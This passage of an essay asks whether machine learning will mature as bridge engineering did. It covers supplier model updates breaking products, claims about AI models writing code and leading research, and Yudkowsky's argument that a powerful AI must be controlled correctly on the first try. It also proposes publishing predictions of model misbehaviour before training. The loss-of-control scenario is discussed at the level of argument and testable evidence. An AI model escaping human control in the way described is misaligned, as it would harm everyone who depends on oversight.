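| Giving a model reliable honesty and restraint | Craft | Developers try a method and test the result |

This describes the present better than a single label does. It also explains why Rahimi and LeCun could both be partly right, since Rahimi was thinking about reliance on finished systems and LeCun was thinking about invention.

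The maturity of some activities would be a poor guide to safety if less mature activities undermined them. There is already some evidence that this happens. Pan and colleagues found that new versions of a supplier's model could break the products built on it, so one team had to keep old models running alongside the new ones. A product team can follow every good practice and still depend on a model whose training it cannot inspect. If investigators kept tracing failures in well-run products to unexplained changes in the underlying model, the activities that seemed mature would not be, because their methods would work only until the next update.

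### If the stages don't apply

The most pessimistic view is that machine learning will not develop as bridge and boiler engineering did at all. Supporters of this view can give three reasons, and each needs separate evidence.

**Knowledge may go out of date before anyone can codify it.** Redwine and Riddle's 15 to 20 years is a long time in a field where companies replace their best models within months. Shaw says in her slides that handbooks already appear too slowly for software, but that engineers can put knowledge into tools and frameworks instead, and that continuous updates do not change the fundamental principles. The checklists support her, because most of Breck's tests and Booking.com's attributes apply to any type of model. But they cover data, code and operations, and advice on how to prompt or restrain a particular model has not lasted as well. This objection would be much weaker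 if a method for controlling one generation of models worked on the next three without major changes.

**AI may do part of its own engineering.** Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026. It also says Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

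Independent results are less dramatic. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in 2026 that AI tools had increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents two unpublished research questions in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. So far, AI has evidently helped more with writing code than with deciding what is worth building or whether a conclusion is sound.

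Automated engineering does not in itself contradict Shaw's model, since Pennsylvania also uses software to design bridges. But an engineer can check that software against the theory of structures. If a model designs its successor using know-how that nobody has written down, people will get a product without the knowledge that used to come with it. This objection would fail if AI researchers, human or artificial, produced explicit rules that outsiders could use to predict how the next model would behave, because automation would then speed up codification.

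**The first serious failure may leave no survivors to learn from it.** Engineers investigated bridge and boiler disasters that killed tens or hundreds of people, and learned from them. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people would have to control a sufficiently powerful AI correctly on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. His argument holds only if a failure could be that large and safe experiments with weaker systems would not reveal how to prevent it.

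The second requirement is easier to examine now. Nuclear engineers learned a great deal from Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths, and AI developers can study incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. But the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell because of a motion that had not been a problem for heavier bridges, and a more capable model might fail in a way that weaker ones cannot. To test this, developers could publish predictions of how each new model will misbehave, and how often, before they train it. If the predictions were accurate across several large increases in ability, that would be good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. Frequent surprises would support it, even if each one did little harm.
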